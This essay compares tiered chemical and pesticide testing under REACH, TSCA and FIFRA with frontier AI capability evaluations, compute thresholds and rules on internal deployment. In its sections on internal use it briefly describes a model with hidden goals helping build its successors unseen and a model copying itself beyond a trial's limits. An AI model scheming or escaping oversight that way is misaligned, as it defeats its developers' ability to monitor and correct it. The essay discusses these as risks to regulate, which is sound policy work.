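# Tiered hazard testing in chemical and pesticide regulation as a template for evaluating frontier AI models

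## How chemicals are regulated and how frontier AI models are tested

Tiered hazard testing assesses in stages how dangerous a chemical is. A company begins with cheap tests, such as exposing fish to the substance for a few days to find the concentration that kills them. If a result is worrying enough to act as a trigger, the company must run the next tier of tests, which take longer, cost more and come closer to field conditions. The company that wants to sell the product (the registrant, in pesticide law) supplies most of the evidence. A government agency reviews it and can reopen its decision if new evidence comes in.

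Developers and government institutes test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that could cause severe harm. They often run quick automated tests first and slower expert tests afterward, which superficially resembles tiered chemical testing. The US pesticide statute dates from 1947, so regulators have had decades to learn where it works poorly, whereas the British government only started building its AI testing team in 2023. Whether the older system could serve as a template for the newer one depends on which parts are considered, and distinguishing those parts requires some basic vocabulary.

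### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the harm a substance could do under some conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Drain cleaner is hazardous because a bottle contains enough lye to burn a child's throat badly. Exposure is how much of the substance actually reaches anyone. It is close to zero while the bottle is on a high shelf with its safety cap on, and much higher if someone pours the drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle and leaves it on the kitchen table. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both hazard and exposure. Putting the bottle back on the shelf reduces the risk without changing the hazard.

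The terms "hazard" and "exposure" carry over to AI if exposure means who can use a model, how widely, and with what safeguards. A model that can break into a power company's network has the same hazard on an isolated machine in the developer's office as on a public website, but the exposure is far greater on the website.

Some laws restrict substances based on hazard alone. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it against artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, critics called the rats' doses unrealistic. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay in the Substack newsletter Elicitation, describes that dispute as part of a wider breakdown. By the early 1980s several US agencies were drawing very different risk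 estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated from high doses to low ones in different ways, and both industry and public-interest groups sued.

Congress and the FDA turned to the National Academy of Sciences, and in 1983 its National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known in the field as the Red Book. It divides risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, assessors establish whether a substance can cause a given harm, for instance whether rats that eat it develop more tumours than rats that don't. In dose-response assessment, they work out how the harm grows with the amount. In exposure assessment, they estimate who is exposed, by what route, and how much they take in. In risk characterization, they combine these results to state how likely the harm is, in whom, and how sure they are.

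Dose-response has caused the most lasting trouble. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that people take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, and that people are as sensitive as rats. If risk is proportional to dose, the human risk is 10% × (0.01 ÷ 100), or one in 100,000, which comes to 3,000 cases in a country of 300 million. If the chemical causes no tumours below a threshold of 1 milligram per kilogram, there are no cases. Nobody can tell from a rat study which is right, because it would take too many rats to detect an effect that small. Assessors therefore have to choose an assumption, and their risk estimate depends largely on which one they choose.

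This is why the Red Book committee also wanted agencies to separate risk assessment, which means estimating the harm and stating how certain the estimate is, from risk management, which means choosing a response. People who do both at once can skew the assessment towards the policy they want, then present that policy as a scientific conclusion. The committee wanted assessors to state their assumptions openly and leave the choice of an acceptable risk to somebody accountable for it.

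The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the main US chemical laws, still describes its pesticide work in this order. According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, the agency prepares risk assessments, scientific experts review them, and only then does the agency make risk management decisions. Elsewhere in the agency, the separation between assessment and management is under pressure. In an April 2026 memo, EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told staff to review decisions based on the Integrated Risk Information System, a central programme that estimates how toxic individual chemicals are. He also gave the offices that run the regulatory programmes a larger role in assessing risk, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). ProPublica, which obtained the memo, reported that more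 than 500 assessments were in doubt. Fotouhi's stated reason was that the programme's cautious estimates had inflated concern about risk. Whether or not that criticism of the science is fair, the change moves assessment closer to the people who write the rules.

### Four laws

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) covers every pesticide sold in the United States, including imports. The term "pesticide" includes weedkillers, rat poison and chemicals that make crops drop their leaves. EPA must register a pesticide before it can be sold. The applicant submits studies that follow EPA's guidelines and must show that the product, in ordinary use, "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". To judge whether harm is unreasonable, EPA weighs it against the benefits to farmers and others. Residues on food must meet a stricter standard, a "reasonable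 certainty of no harm", under which benefits do not count. Registrations are not guaranteed to last, since EPA reviews each one at least every 15 years, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains in *Pesticides*.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the US law for industrial chemicals, such as paint solvents and flame retardants. Pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics have their own statutes. A company that wants to make a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice, as described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Toxic Substances Control Act*. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it can limit the chemical's uses or volume, or ban it, according to LIMSWiki's *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, a company could go ahead if EPA did not act within the 90-day review period. EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical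 before production starts, so the notice is much closer to an application for approval.

REACH is the EU's regulation on industrial chemicals. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering all substances that companies make in or import into the EU in quantities above one tonne a year. Under the slogan "no data, no market", the company must register the substance with the European Chemicals Agency and submit its identity, uses and toxicology. Registration does not certify that a substance is safe. For most substances, the company may sell once it has filed a complete dossier, and the agency and the member states examine some dossiers afterwards. Only users of substances of very high concern need a special authorization. The EU can also restrict any chemical that poses a serious risk.

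The EU regulates crop pesticides under a separate law, Regulation 1107/2009, which does require permission before sale, in two stages. First, a national authority assesses the company's dossier on the active substance (the ingredient that kills pests), the European Food Safety Authority organizes a review of that assessment, the member states vote, and the European Commission approves the substance. Each member state then authorizes the individual products that contain it. Somewhat like the Delaney Clause, the regulation generally bars the Commission from approving a substance that regulators class as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless people's exposure to it is negligible. A US regulator with the same study would also consider the product's value to growers.

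### Testing frontier models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act for long stretches without human control. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the main methods. In the simplest, the model answers a set of questions and another model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In a "capture the flag" exercise, evaluators give the model software tools and have it break into a target computer to find a hidden piece of text. Expert red-teamers, specialists who try to get dangerous help out of the model, may spend far longer on a single scenario. In a human uplift study, evaluators compare how well people do a task with the model and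 with existing tools such as internet search.

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. They use harmless tasks that call for similar skills and hope that the results carry over, much as toxicologists hope that results in rats carry over to people. Evaluators also face a problem that toxicologists don't, because a model's performance depends on how hard they try to bring out its abilities with better prompts, access to tools or extra training. If they try too little, a dangerous model will look safe. This effort is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as necessary to avoid underestimating what models can do.

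In Red Book terms, a capability evaluation is mostly hazard identification. A high score on a hacking test shows that a harm is possible. It does not show who would attempt it, how many of them have access, whether the safeguards would stop them or how much damage would follow. The institute's own staff wrote that evaluation results do not translate into assessments of risk without detailed modelling of how a capability could lead to harm.

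Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and government institutes run some too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence, mentions that the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, as LawAI reported in *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). Evaluators outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, also test models by arrangement with the companies. None of this testing amounts to a licence. The British institute's early view was that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe, and that evaluators could at best check the companies' claims and find weaknesses for the companies to fix.

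What happens after a bad result depends largely on the developer's frontier safety framework. This is a published policy on what the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in 2023. Each developer sets its own thresholds, usually runs the tests, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Red Book committee wanted the testing kept separate from the judgment about acceptable risk, but the two may not be very separate within a single company that has a launch date to meet.

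Governments have begun to step in, but they don't yet have a settled procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public in July 2026 after testing with the Commerce Department. A pesticide company applying under FIFRA may wait a long time, but it knows which studies to submit and to whom.

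### Who has compared the two

Proposals for regulating AI usually take drug approval as their model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several such proposals, including one that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made to Congress in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, was still calling for an FDA-style process in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). Even Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like a drug. The White House soon softened the remark, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which strongly opposes the idea. Its main objection is delay, since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while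 an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

Much of this debate relies on the broad "FDA for AI" analogy, which the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls a blunt instrument. Carpenter and Ezell, who also complain of vague metaphors, offer a more useful definition of approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They had medicines in mind, and they doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make such a regime workable. Their definition fits FIFRA just as well, but not ordinary registration under REACH.

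Pesticides may be a closer parallel to AI models than drugs are. A patient takes a drug for their own benefit and bears most of the risk. A pesticide is designed to be toxic, and much of the harm falls on people and animals with no part in the sale, such as neighbours downwind or fish in a stream. Likewise, when a model helps criminals attack a hospital's computers, the victims had no part in supplying or using the model. The parallel is far from exact, since a farmer who sprays is not usually trying to hurt anyone, but a law built around harm to third parties at least addresses the same kind of problem.

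Repeated searches have found no detailed proposal to use staged chemical or pesticide testing as the template for evaluating frontier models, so comparisons between particular parts of the two systems are new unless an author is named for them. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* lists eight fields whose experts the company gathered to see what AI testing could learn from them. The list includes pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear energy but not chemicals or pesticides, and the closest field on it is nanoscience. McKernon and colleagues cite REACH as one of several precedents for a national register of AI models, but they borrow its registration and not its testing, and they want the register to come without licences or compulsory standards.

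The earliest direct attempt to apply chemical regulation to AI seems to be a blog post by Leigh Dodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Dodds asked what would happen if AI companies had to register their systems the way makers of pesticides and other hazardous substances register their products. He was interested in how these laws spread the cost of evidence. Under REACH, companies that register the same substance share their data, partly to avoid repeating animal tests. In the United States, a later manufacturer can rely on an earlier one's studies but has to pay to do so. Dodds imagined something similar for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, with agreed test protocols, pooled data and shared costs. He also suggested that trained models might become available for others to reuse after a period,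 as medicines eventually do.

Dodds called this a thought experiment and admitted that it was neither detailed nor well researched. He also recognised that sharing data only helps where different systems need similar data, which might be rare, and that society may want to ban some uses. He said little about staged testing, beyond remarking that animal tests are the last resort when no other data will do. Six years later, his suggestion about reuse has aged worst. Passing on a frontier model with dangerous abilities would raise exposure to the maximum, and nobody could reverse this afterwards, whereas a pesticide registration can be cancelled.

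The "forever chemicals" essay is instead about the politics of measurement. Its title refers to PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Others had already compared AI to PFAS, for instance in a podcast with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has spent decades fighting PFAS makers, which the Center for Humane Technology released as *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) has since likened unregulated frontier models to chemicals that companies dump in the water. The essay goes further than either by drawing on the system developed to regulate chemicals, above all the Red Book. It predicts a long fight over what counts as evidence about AI, calls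 for more attention to harms that build up slowly, and argues that AI policy should separate measuring risk from deciding whether to accept it. Today, when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of test determined that conclusion.

The essay also acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent does not. The set of chemicals to regulate is also reasonably finite, while new AI models keep appearing. This second difference may be smaller than it sounds, since there were already enough chemicals to overwhelm regulators in the 1970s. The more serious difference is that small changes to a model can alter how safe it is. Drums of the same weedkiller are chemically similar, so results from testing one largely apply to the others. If a developer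 retrains a model slightly or connects it to new tools, earlier test results may no longer apply to the version on sale.

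## What brings a product into testing

A regulator has to decide how much testing to require before anyone knows how toxic a substance is, so the law has to rely on something a company can measure. REACH uses annual tonnage. The list of compulsory studies starts at one tonne a year and grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, with a separate annex to the regulation for each band. A company at 1,000 tonnes must also provide the studies required for the lower bands.

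| Tonnes a year | Annex | Main studies added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, poisoning from a single dose, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | 28 days of repeated doses in rats, a screening study for effects on fertility and offspring, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90 days of repeated doses in rats, effects on the unborn in one species, long-term harm to water fleas and fish |
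| 1,000 or more | X | Effects on the unborn in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, in some cases a long-term cancer study |

The tests in the lowest band mostly detect immediate harm, such as burns or death from a single dose. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) points out that they cannot establish the level of exposure that people should stay below. That takes repeated-dose tests, which are required from 10 tonnes a year. At that tonnage the company must also write a chemical safety report, which has to include an exposure estimate and a description of the risk if the substance proves hazardous in certain ways. In Red Book terms, a company selling nine tonnes a year has identified a few hazards but has hardly begun to assess dose-response.

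At 100 tonnes, a company must propose any new animal study for Annex IX or X to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before running it. The agency publishes the proposal so that anyone who already has the data can come forward. Volume alone can send a company straight to the 90-day rat study, without the 28-day one first. In one decision, ECHA requested the 28-day study only if it did not request the 90-day one.

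The lowest tonnage band has a large gap in its data requirements. For a substance that was on the market before REACH, a company selling one to 10 tonnes may need to supply only physical and chemical data, such as the melting point and flammability, according to CNRS's *Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*. This applies if the company predicts that the substance is not among the most worrying kinds, and that it is either not hazardous or not widely dispersed in use. The European Commission has planned to close gaps in the health data on 5,800 low-tonnage substances. It first meant to propose the change in 2022, then in 2023, but Stoykova found that it had not done so by early 2025.

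### Why weight?

The regulation's preamble, published on EUR-Lex (2007), gives two reasons for basing testing requirements on volume. The amount a company makes gives "an indication of the potential for exposure", and a company with large sales can better afford the tests. Neither reason concerns toxicity, so a tonne of table salt and a tonne of nerve poison start in the same band.

Volume is also only a rough guide to exposure. Suppose a company limits sales of a fragrance ingredient for household sprays to 99 tonnes a year to avoid the 90-day rat study required at 100 tonnes. If 1% of the ingredient ends up in people's bodies, they take in 990 kilograms a year. Another company uses 2,000 tonnes of a solvent a year in a sealed plant, and 0.001% of it, or 20 kilograms, gets into the workers. The solvent is in the top band, although people take in about fifty times as much of the fragrance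 ingredient. The bands also apply to each manufacturer or importer separately, so three importers with 99 tonnes each could put 297 tonnes on the market without any of them reaching the 100-tonne band.

The annexes allow some correction for this. CNRS gives the example of a substance that workers are exposed to only a few days a month under good controls, which may not need long-term studies. The rules can also add studies where there is a good reason. But someone has to argue for either change, whereas the tonnage can be taken from the company's records.

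### Notice before manufacture

TSCA has no minimum quantity for review. A European company can make half a tonne of a new catalyst without registering it, while in the United States EPA reviews even minute amounts, as the National Law Review's *Structuring Catalyst LVEs for Success Amid the Backlog* (2026) explains. The review programme, which EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* calls a "gatekeeper", covers any industrial chemical not on the agency's inventory of substances already in commerce.

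The company must file its premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports the chemical. The notice describes the chemical's structure, how the company will make it and in what quantity, its intended uses, how many people will be exposed to it, and where the waste will go. Because the deadline is tied to manufacture, oversight starts before anyone has bought the chemical.

The notice often contains little evidence, because the company has to submit the test data it already has but does not have to run new tests, and many companies have little data. EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* acknowledges that the agency often has to predict a chemical's effects by comparing it with tested molecules of similar structure. Under that 1988 policy, EPA looks more closely at chemicals with an expected volume of 100,000 kilograms a year or more. It can then require tests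 if, for instance, more than 1,000 workers would be exposed or the chemical would be in a consumer product.

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a faster review that EPA is supposed to finish in 30 days. For a new chemical made at five tonnes a year, the European company must therefore supply basic test results, though the agency may never examine them closely. The American company may have no test results, but EPA is supposed to look at the chemical before production starts.

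EPA also has an exemption that does not depend on volume. To qualify, a company must show that consumers will not be exposed, that the public will have little or no exposure, and that any worker exposure is well controlled. EPA's *Low Releases and Low Exposures (LoREX) Exemption for New Chemicals Review* explains that volume alone is "only an indirect indicator of exposures and releases". Exposure is a better measure but harder to check, because EPA has to rely on the company's description of its own plant. EPA therefore holds the company to the uses, controls and, in most cases, factory sites it described. PFAS and certain other long-lasting chemicals that build up in living things cannot qualify, even if a company contains them carefully.

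### Trials before sale

Companies need to try out a chemical before they know whether it is worth selling, and a full review at that stage would stop many ideas early. TSCA therefore exempts small quantities made solely for research, limited to what the research reasonably needs. Companies do not have to apply for this exemption, according to *Exemptions From TSCA §5 PMN Requirements*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still requires them to review what they know about health risks, warn people who may be exposed about any risk, and put a technically qualified person in charge.

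A company that wants to test-market a new chemical needs EPA's approval. Under the rule on FindLaw, its application for a test-marketing exemption states the most it will make, the most people it will supply, and the most people who could be exposed, along with the length and route of exposure. EPA reviews the application in 45 days, and the company may not start production for the trial until the agency approves it. Some companies apply for the exemption and file a premanufacture notice at the same time. According to EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the agency suspects that these companies may be trying to get a 90-day review done in 45, and it denies the exemption if the market test is not genuine.

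Pesticides have to be tried outdoors, so under FIFRA a company can get an experimental use permit, which allows it to distribute an unregistered pesticide to named participants for a trial. The application covers the amount of pesticide, the acreage, dates and sites of the trial, and the results of earlier toxicity tests. Every container must carry the words "For Experimental Use Only".

But EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* generally requires no permit for laboratory and greenhouse tests, field trials on up to 10 acres, or trials on up to one acre of water. If there is no approved limit for residues on the crop, the company has to destroy the crop or feed it to experimental animals. A new swimming-pool disinfectant still needs a permit, even though a pool is much smaller than an acre, because people swim in it. EPA may also require a permit for a small trial of a genetically altered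 microbe, because microbes can multiply and spread beyond the plot.

### AI models used inside the company

These trial rules have already been applied to AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. The most capable models are used this way first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version has. The main risks it describes are that a model with hidden goals could help build its own successors before outsiders knew it existed, and that a company could quietly gain enough power from such models to threaten democratic institutions.

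Stix and colleagues reviewed how several industries handle products before release. They focused most on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they judged closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. They found that companies in these fields have to assess risks and observe limits before selling anything, and often need a permit. They based their proposal for internal usage policies on the cap on how many people may receive a test-marketed chemical. These policies would specify which staff and AI systems may use an unreleased model, and for what purposes. They also want developers to test models for hidden scheming before using them internally, and to share the results with selected officials.

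The chemical precedent is weaker than the study suggests. Stix and colleagues write that testing a new pesticide before it goes on the market cannot begin without a permit, but most laboratory, greenhouse and small-plot work needs none. TSCA's research exemption relies on companies to police themselves. These laws therefore support tighter control as a trial grows or reaches people who never agreed to take part, but not a government permit every time a developer tries out a new model. The study's own proposals are even less strict, since they are recommendations to companies and many of the measures would apply only after some warning sign.

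A small quantity of a model is also hard to define. A few researchers probing a new model on isolated machines are doing something like a greenhouse test. If the same model runs as thousands of copies with permission to change the company's code, the trial is no longer small, even if everyone involved is an employee. EPA's rule for microbes fits this case better than its 10-acre rule, because a model that can copy itself or shape its successors may not stay within the limits of the original trial.

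*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill deal with internal use of AI. Making the first commercial batch of a chemical is a definite event that the law can attach duties to, but an AI model can move gradually from experiment to daily work without such an event. The model can also change every week through further training and new tools, so by March it may be rather different from the system reviewed in January.

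The two state laws deal with internal use most directly. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks that internal use could cause and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company test-marketing a solvent has to give EPA numbers, and a similar rule for AI would be easier to enforce than an undefined term. It could require developers to declare the maximum number of staff using the model, the number of copies running at once and the systems the model may alter, and then to report when they exceed those limits.

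Kwon and Casper think the EU Act probably covers most models that companies use internally in the EU, though this reading is untested. The detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market. Under the federal bill, the ban on deploying a model without complying takes effect only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Officials could demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before then, but only if they knew the model existed. New York requires large developers to register, but registration doesn't identify the models they are running. Regulators in all these cases depend heavily on companies' own accounts. EPA does too, but it at least gets a separate notice for each new chemical.

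### Compute thresholds

AI laws also need an entry rule, and most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, and the RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, much as REACH spares companies that sell too little to afford the tests.

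Compute is practical in the same way as tonnage. It is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts, which leaves time to arrange tests. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure, while compute is a proxy for capability, which is closer to hazard. Nobody can tell from a model's training compute how many people will use it.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how a capable model can fall below the compute thresholds. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.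 Outside estimates for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, which would put it over the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 on many standard tests with about a sixth of the compute.

This error grows with time. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and some dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today. It would take 10²⁵ in two years and 5 × 10²⁴ in three, so a developer could then reach it without crossing the EU threshold. Tonnage bands don't have this problem, because the amount of solvent people are exposed to per tonne doesn't change over time.

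The two errors also differ in how much harm can get through. The company that stops at 99 tonnes avoids a study, but it also limits how much of the substance can reach people. If the fragrance becomes popular and sales pass 100 tonnes, the company moves up a band and must do the study. Staying under a compute threshold does not limit how widely a model is used. DeepSeek published its model's weights for anyone to download, and the model's training compute stays the same however many people download them.

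As a partial remedy, the EU Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The Commission may consider how widely the model is used, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion is the closest equivalent in AI law to a tonnage band, but it applies only if the Commission chooses to act, whereas a REACH registrant moves up a band automatically.

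Toh and Jain argue that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" for scrutiny, because it becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. In their scheme, a regulator would judge a model by its compute, its results on capability tests, how independently it can act, and how serious the consequences could be in the field where it is used. The regulator would then put the model in the highest tier indicated by any of these criteria. A very large training run would therefore be enough to guarantee close scrutiny, as would a strong result on a test of a skill such as hacking, even if the model's training run was small.

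This seems right, and it answers most of the objection to compute thresholds. But somebody has to test the small models to find out which ones are dangerous, and public repositories hold millions of models, many of them variants of a few originals. TSCA suggests an approach that takes less work, which is to require a short notice for anything new, however small, and to review most of it quickly. For AI this might mean a brief set of automated tests for each new base model, with fuller testing for the few that do worryingly well. The quick reviews do have to happen, though. EPA was supposed to review notices for low-volume chemicals in 30 days, but it let some sit for many months.

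## How one chemical test triggers the next

The regulator uses a product's first test results to decide how much more testing the company must do. EPA has spelled out these rules for microbial pesticides, which are bacteria, fungi, viruses and other microbes that growers use against pests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Microbial Pesticides* (2007) contains one sequence of tests for harm to people and another for harm to wildlife and plants. Each is a table of studies arranged in tiers, with numbered notes that give the trigger for each study.

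### Poison, infection and disease

Nearly every applicant must complete Tier I of the human sequence. Laboratory staff give animals the microbe by mouth, through the lungs and by injection, then observe the effects. For a virus, a test on cultured cells replaces the injection. The company also checks whether the finished product irritates skin or eyes, and must report any allergic reactions it knows of in people or domestic animals.

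The next step depends on how the animals react. The microbe may be toxic (it poisons them), infective (it can settle and multiply in their bodies) or pathogenic (it causes disease). A microbe can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the bacterium behind botulism can poison people through badly canned beans without infecting them, and most gut bacteria live in people without making them ill.

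| Tier | Study | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| I | Single doses by mouth, lung and injection; irritation tests on the product | None; nearly all applicants must do these |
| II | Toxicity of the poisonous component | Significant poisoning in Tier I, without disease or significant infection |
| II | Repeated exposure to the microbe | Significant infection or unusual persistence in Tier I, without disease or poisoning |
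| III | Fertility and reproduction | Significant infection without illness in the repeated-exposure study, or a virus that can persist or multiply in mammalian cells, or certain microbes that are hard to classify or purify |
| III | Cancer | A known or suspected cancer-causing virus, or a component with significant toxicity in Tier II |
| III | Effects on the immune system | A known or suspected virus that can harm the immune system |
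| III | Analysis of ability to infect people and cause disease | Signs of disease in Tier I or II, or a close relation to a human pathogen |

Each trigger leads to a study of the particular problem that turned up. If the microbe poisoned the animals, the company tests the poisonous component much as it would test a chemical. If the microbe stayed in their bodies without hurting them, the company tests whether longer exposure does any harm. The testing required under REACH's tonnage bands, by contrast, depends little on earlier results.

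Some microbes skip Tier II. A virus that multiplies in mammalian cells can go straight from the Tier I cell test to a reproduction study. A microbe that infects the test animals and makes them ill triggers neither Tier II study, because both apply only when there is no disease. EPA may instead ask for the Tier III analysis of whether the microbe could infect people, which can draw on published research, the microbe's genome and new experiments. Many companies would presumably drop the product at that point.

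### One bacterium, two sequences

Suppose a company wants to sell a bacterium that infects and kills mosquito larvae, for spraying on flooded rice fields. In Tier I, no laboratory animal falls ill. Most clear the bacterium within days, but those that inhaled it still have live bacteria in their lungs five weeks later. EPA considers this unusual persistence, so the company has to run the repeated-exposure study, again through the lungs. This time the animals clear the bacterium between doses and stay healthy. There is no virus and no sign of a poison, so nothing triggers the reproduction, cancer or immune studies, and the human-health testing ends at Tier II. If the bacterium had infected the animals without making them ill, the company would also have had to study fertility.

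The wildlife tests go less well. Because the company wants to spray the bacterium directly into fresh water, Tier I includes two species of fish as well as aquatic invertebrates, birds and honey bees. The fish and birds are unharmed, but the water fleas become infected and die. This result triggers a Tier II "environmental expression" test, which examines how well the bacterium survives in fresh water and so how much of it wildlife would encounter. After three months, the bacterium is still multiplying in the mud.

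The company must now run several Tier III studies. One measures how harm to the water fleas grows with the dose. Others test aquatic invertebrates in more depth and follow fish through a whole life cycle. The fish study is required even though the fish in Tier I were fine, because disease in any aquatic Tier I study triggers it. EPA can also require an ecosystem test to see whether spraying would upset the balance of populations. If the laboratory results point to harm under normal use, the company moves to Tier IV and tests the bacterium in artificial ponds or real rice fields. Tier IV has no standard protocol, so the company has to agree on a protocol with EPA for each product.

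In Red Book terms, the wildlife sequence starts with hazard identification, then moves to exposure and finally to dose-response. This order saves money. If the bacterium had died within a day of reaching the water, the company could probably have avoided most of the later work, no matter how deadly the bacterium was to water fleas in the laboratory.

Even after a Tier IV trigger, EPA can register a product for sale and let the company do the field study later, as a form of monitoring, if restrictions on use keep the potential for unreasonable harm minimal in the meantime. Growers might therefore be spraying the bacterium while researchers are still studying its effects on rice fields.

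EPA can waive listed studies or require additional ones. The preamble to the microbial rule, *Biochemical and Microbial Pesticide Data Requirements* (EPA, 2007), explains that a "required" study is more likely than not to be needed, while a "conditionally required" study is less likely to be. It encourages companies to meet with EPA staff before applying to discuss which studies existing data might replace and which ones EPA might waive. The company must still request each waiver, and signed minutes of the meeting record the reasons. EPA's guidance on bees (2016) says the agency can also require data beyond the listed studies where it needs them.

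The wording also leaves room for judgment, because the notes set no numerical threshold for "significant" infectivity or "unusual" persistence. A company might argue that five weeks in the lungs is normal for a bacterium that forms tough spores, and a toxicologist at EPA would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

### Triggers with numbers

For chemical pesticides, EPA leaves less to judgment by calculating a risk quotient. EPA's *Appendix E. The Risk Quotient Method and Levels of Concern* defines it as the estimated exposure divided by a measure of toxicity:

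risk quotient = estimated exposure ÷ toxicity endpoint

The toxicity endpoint is a concentration or dose taken from a study. For short-term (acute) harm, it is usually the concentration that kills half the animals (the LC50). For long-term (chronic) harm, it is typically the highest concentration at which researchers saw no effect on growth, survival or reproduction.

EPA compares the quotient with a level of concern, a fixed number above which it considers taking action. For fish and aquatic invertebrates, the level is 0.5 for acute harm and 1 for chronic harm, according to *EPA's Aquatic Life Benchmarks* (2022), a factsheet from AAPCO, the association of state pesticide officials. The acute level has to be lower because its endpoint is a concentration that kills half the animals, and a level of 1 would let the estimated concentration reach that point before EPA considered acting. EPA is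 stricter still about endangered species, with an acute level of 0.1 for endangered birds, for example.

For a hypothetical orchard insecticide, EPA's model predicts a peak of 3 micrograms per litre in a nearby pond, and the LC50 for water fleas is 5. The acute quotient is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The predicted three-week average is 1.2 micrograms per litre, and the highest concentration with no effect on water fleas' reproduction is 0.5. The chronic quotient is 1.2 ÷ 0.5, or 2.4, which is above the threshold of 1.

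The company offers to leave a strip unsprayed beside the water, which halves both exposure estimates. The acute quotient falls to 0.3, below the level of concern, but the chronic quotient is still too high at 1.2. The company can widen the strip or pay for a more realistic study in the hope of showing that the pond would be all right.

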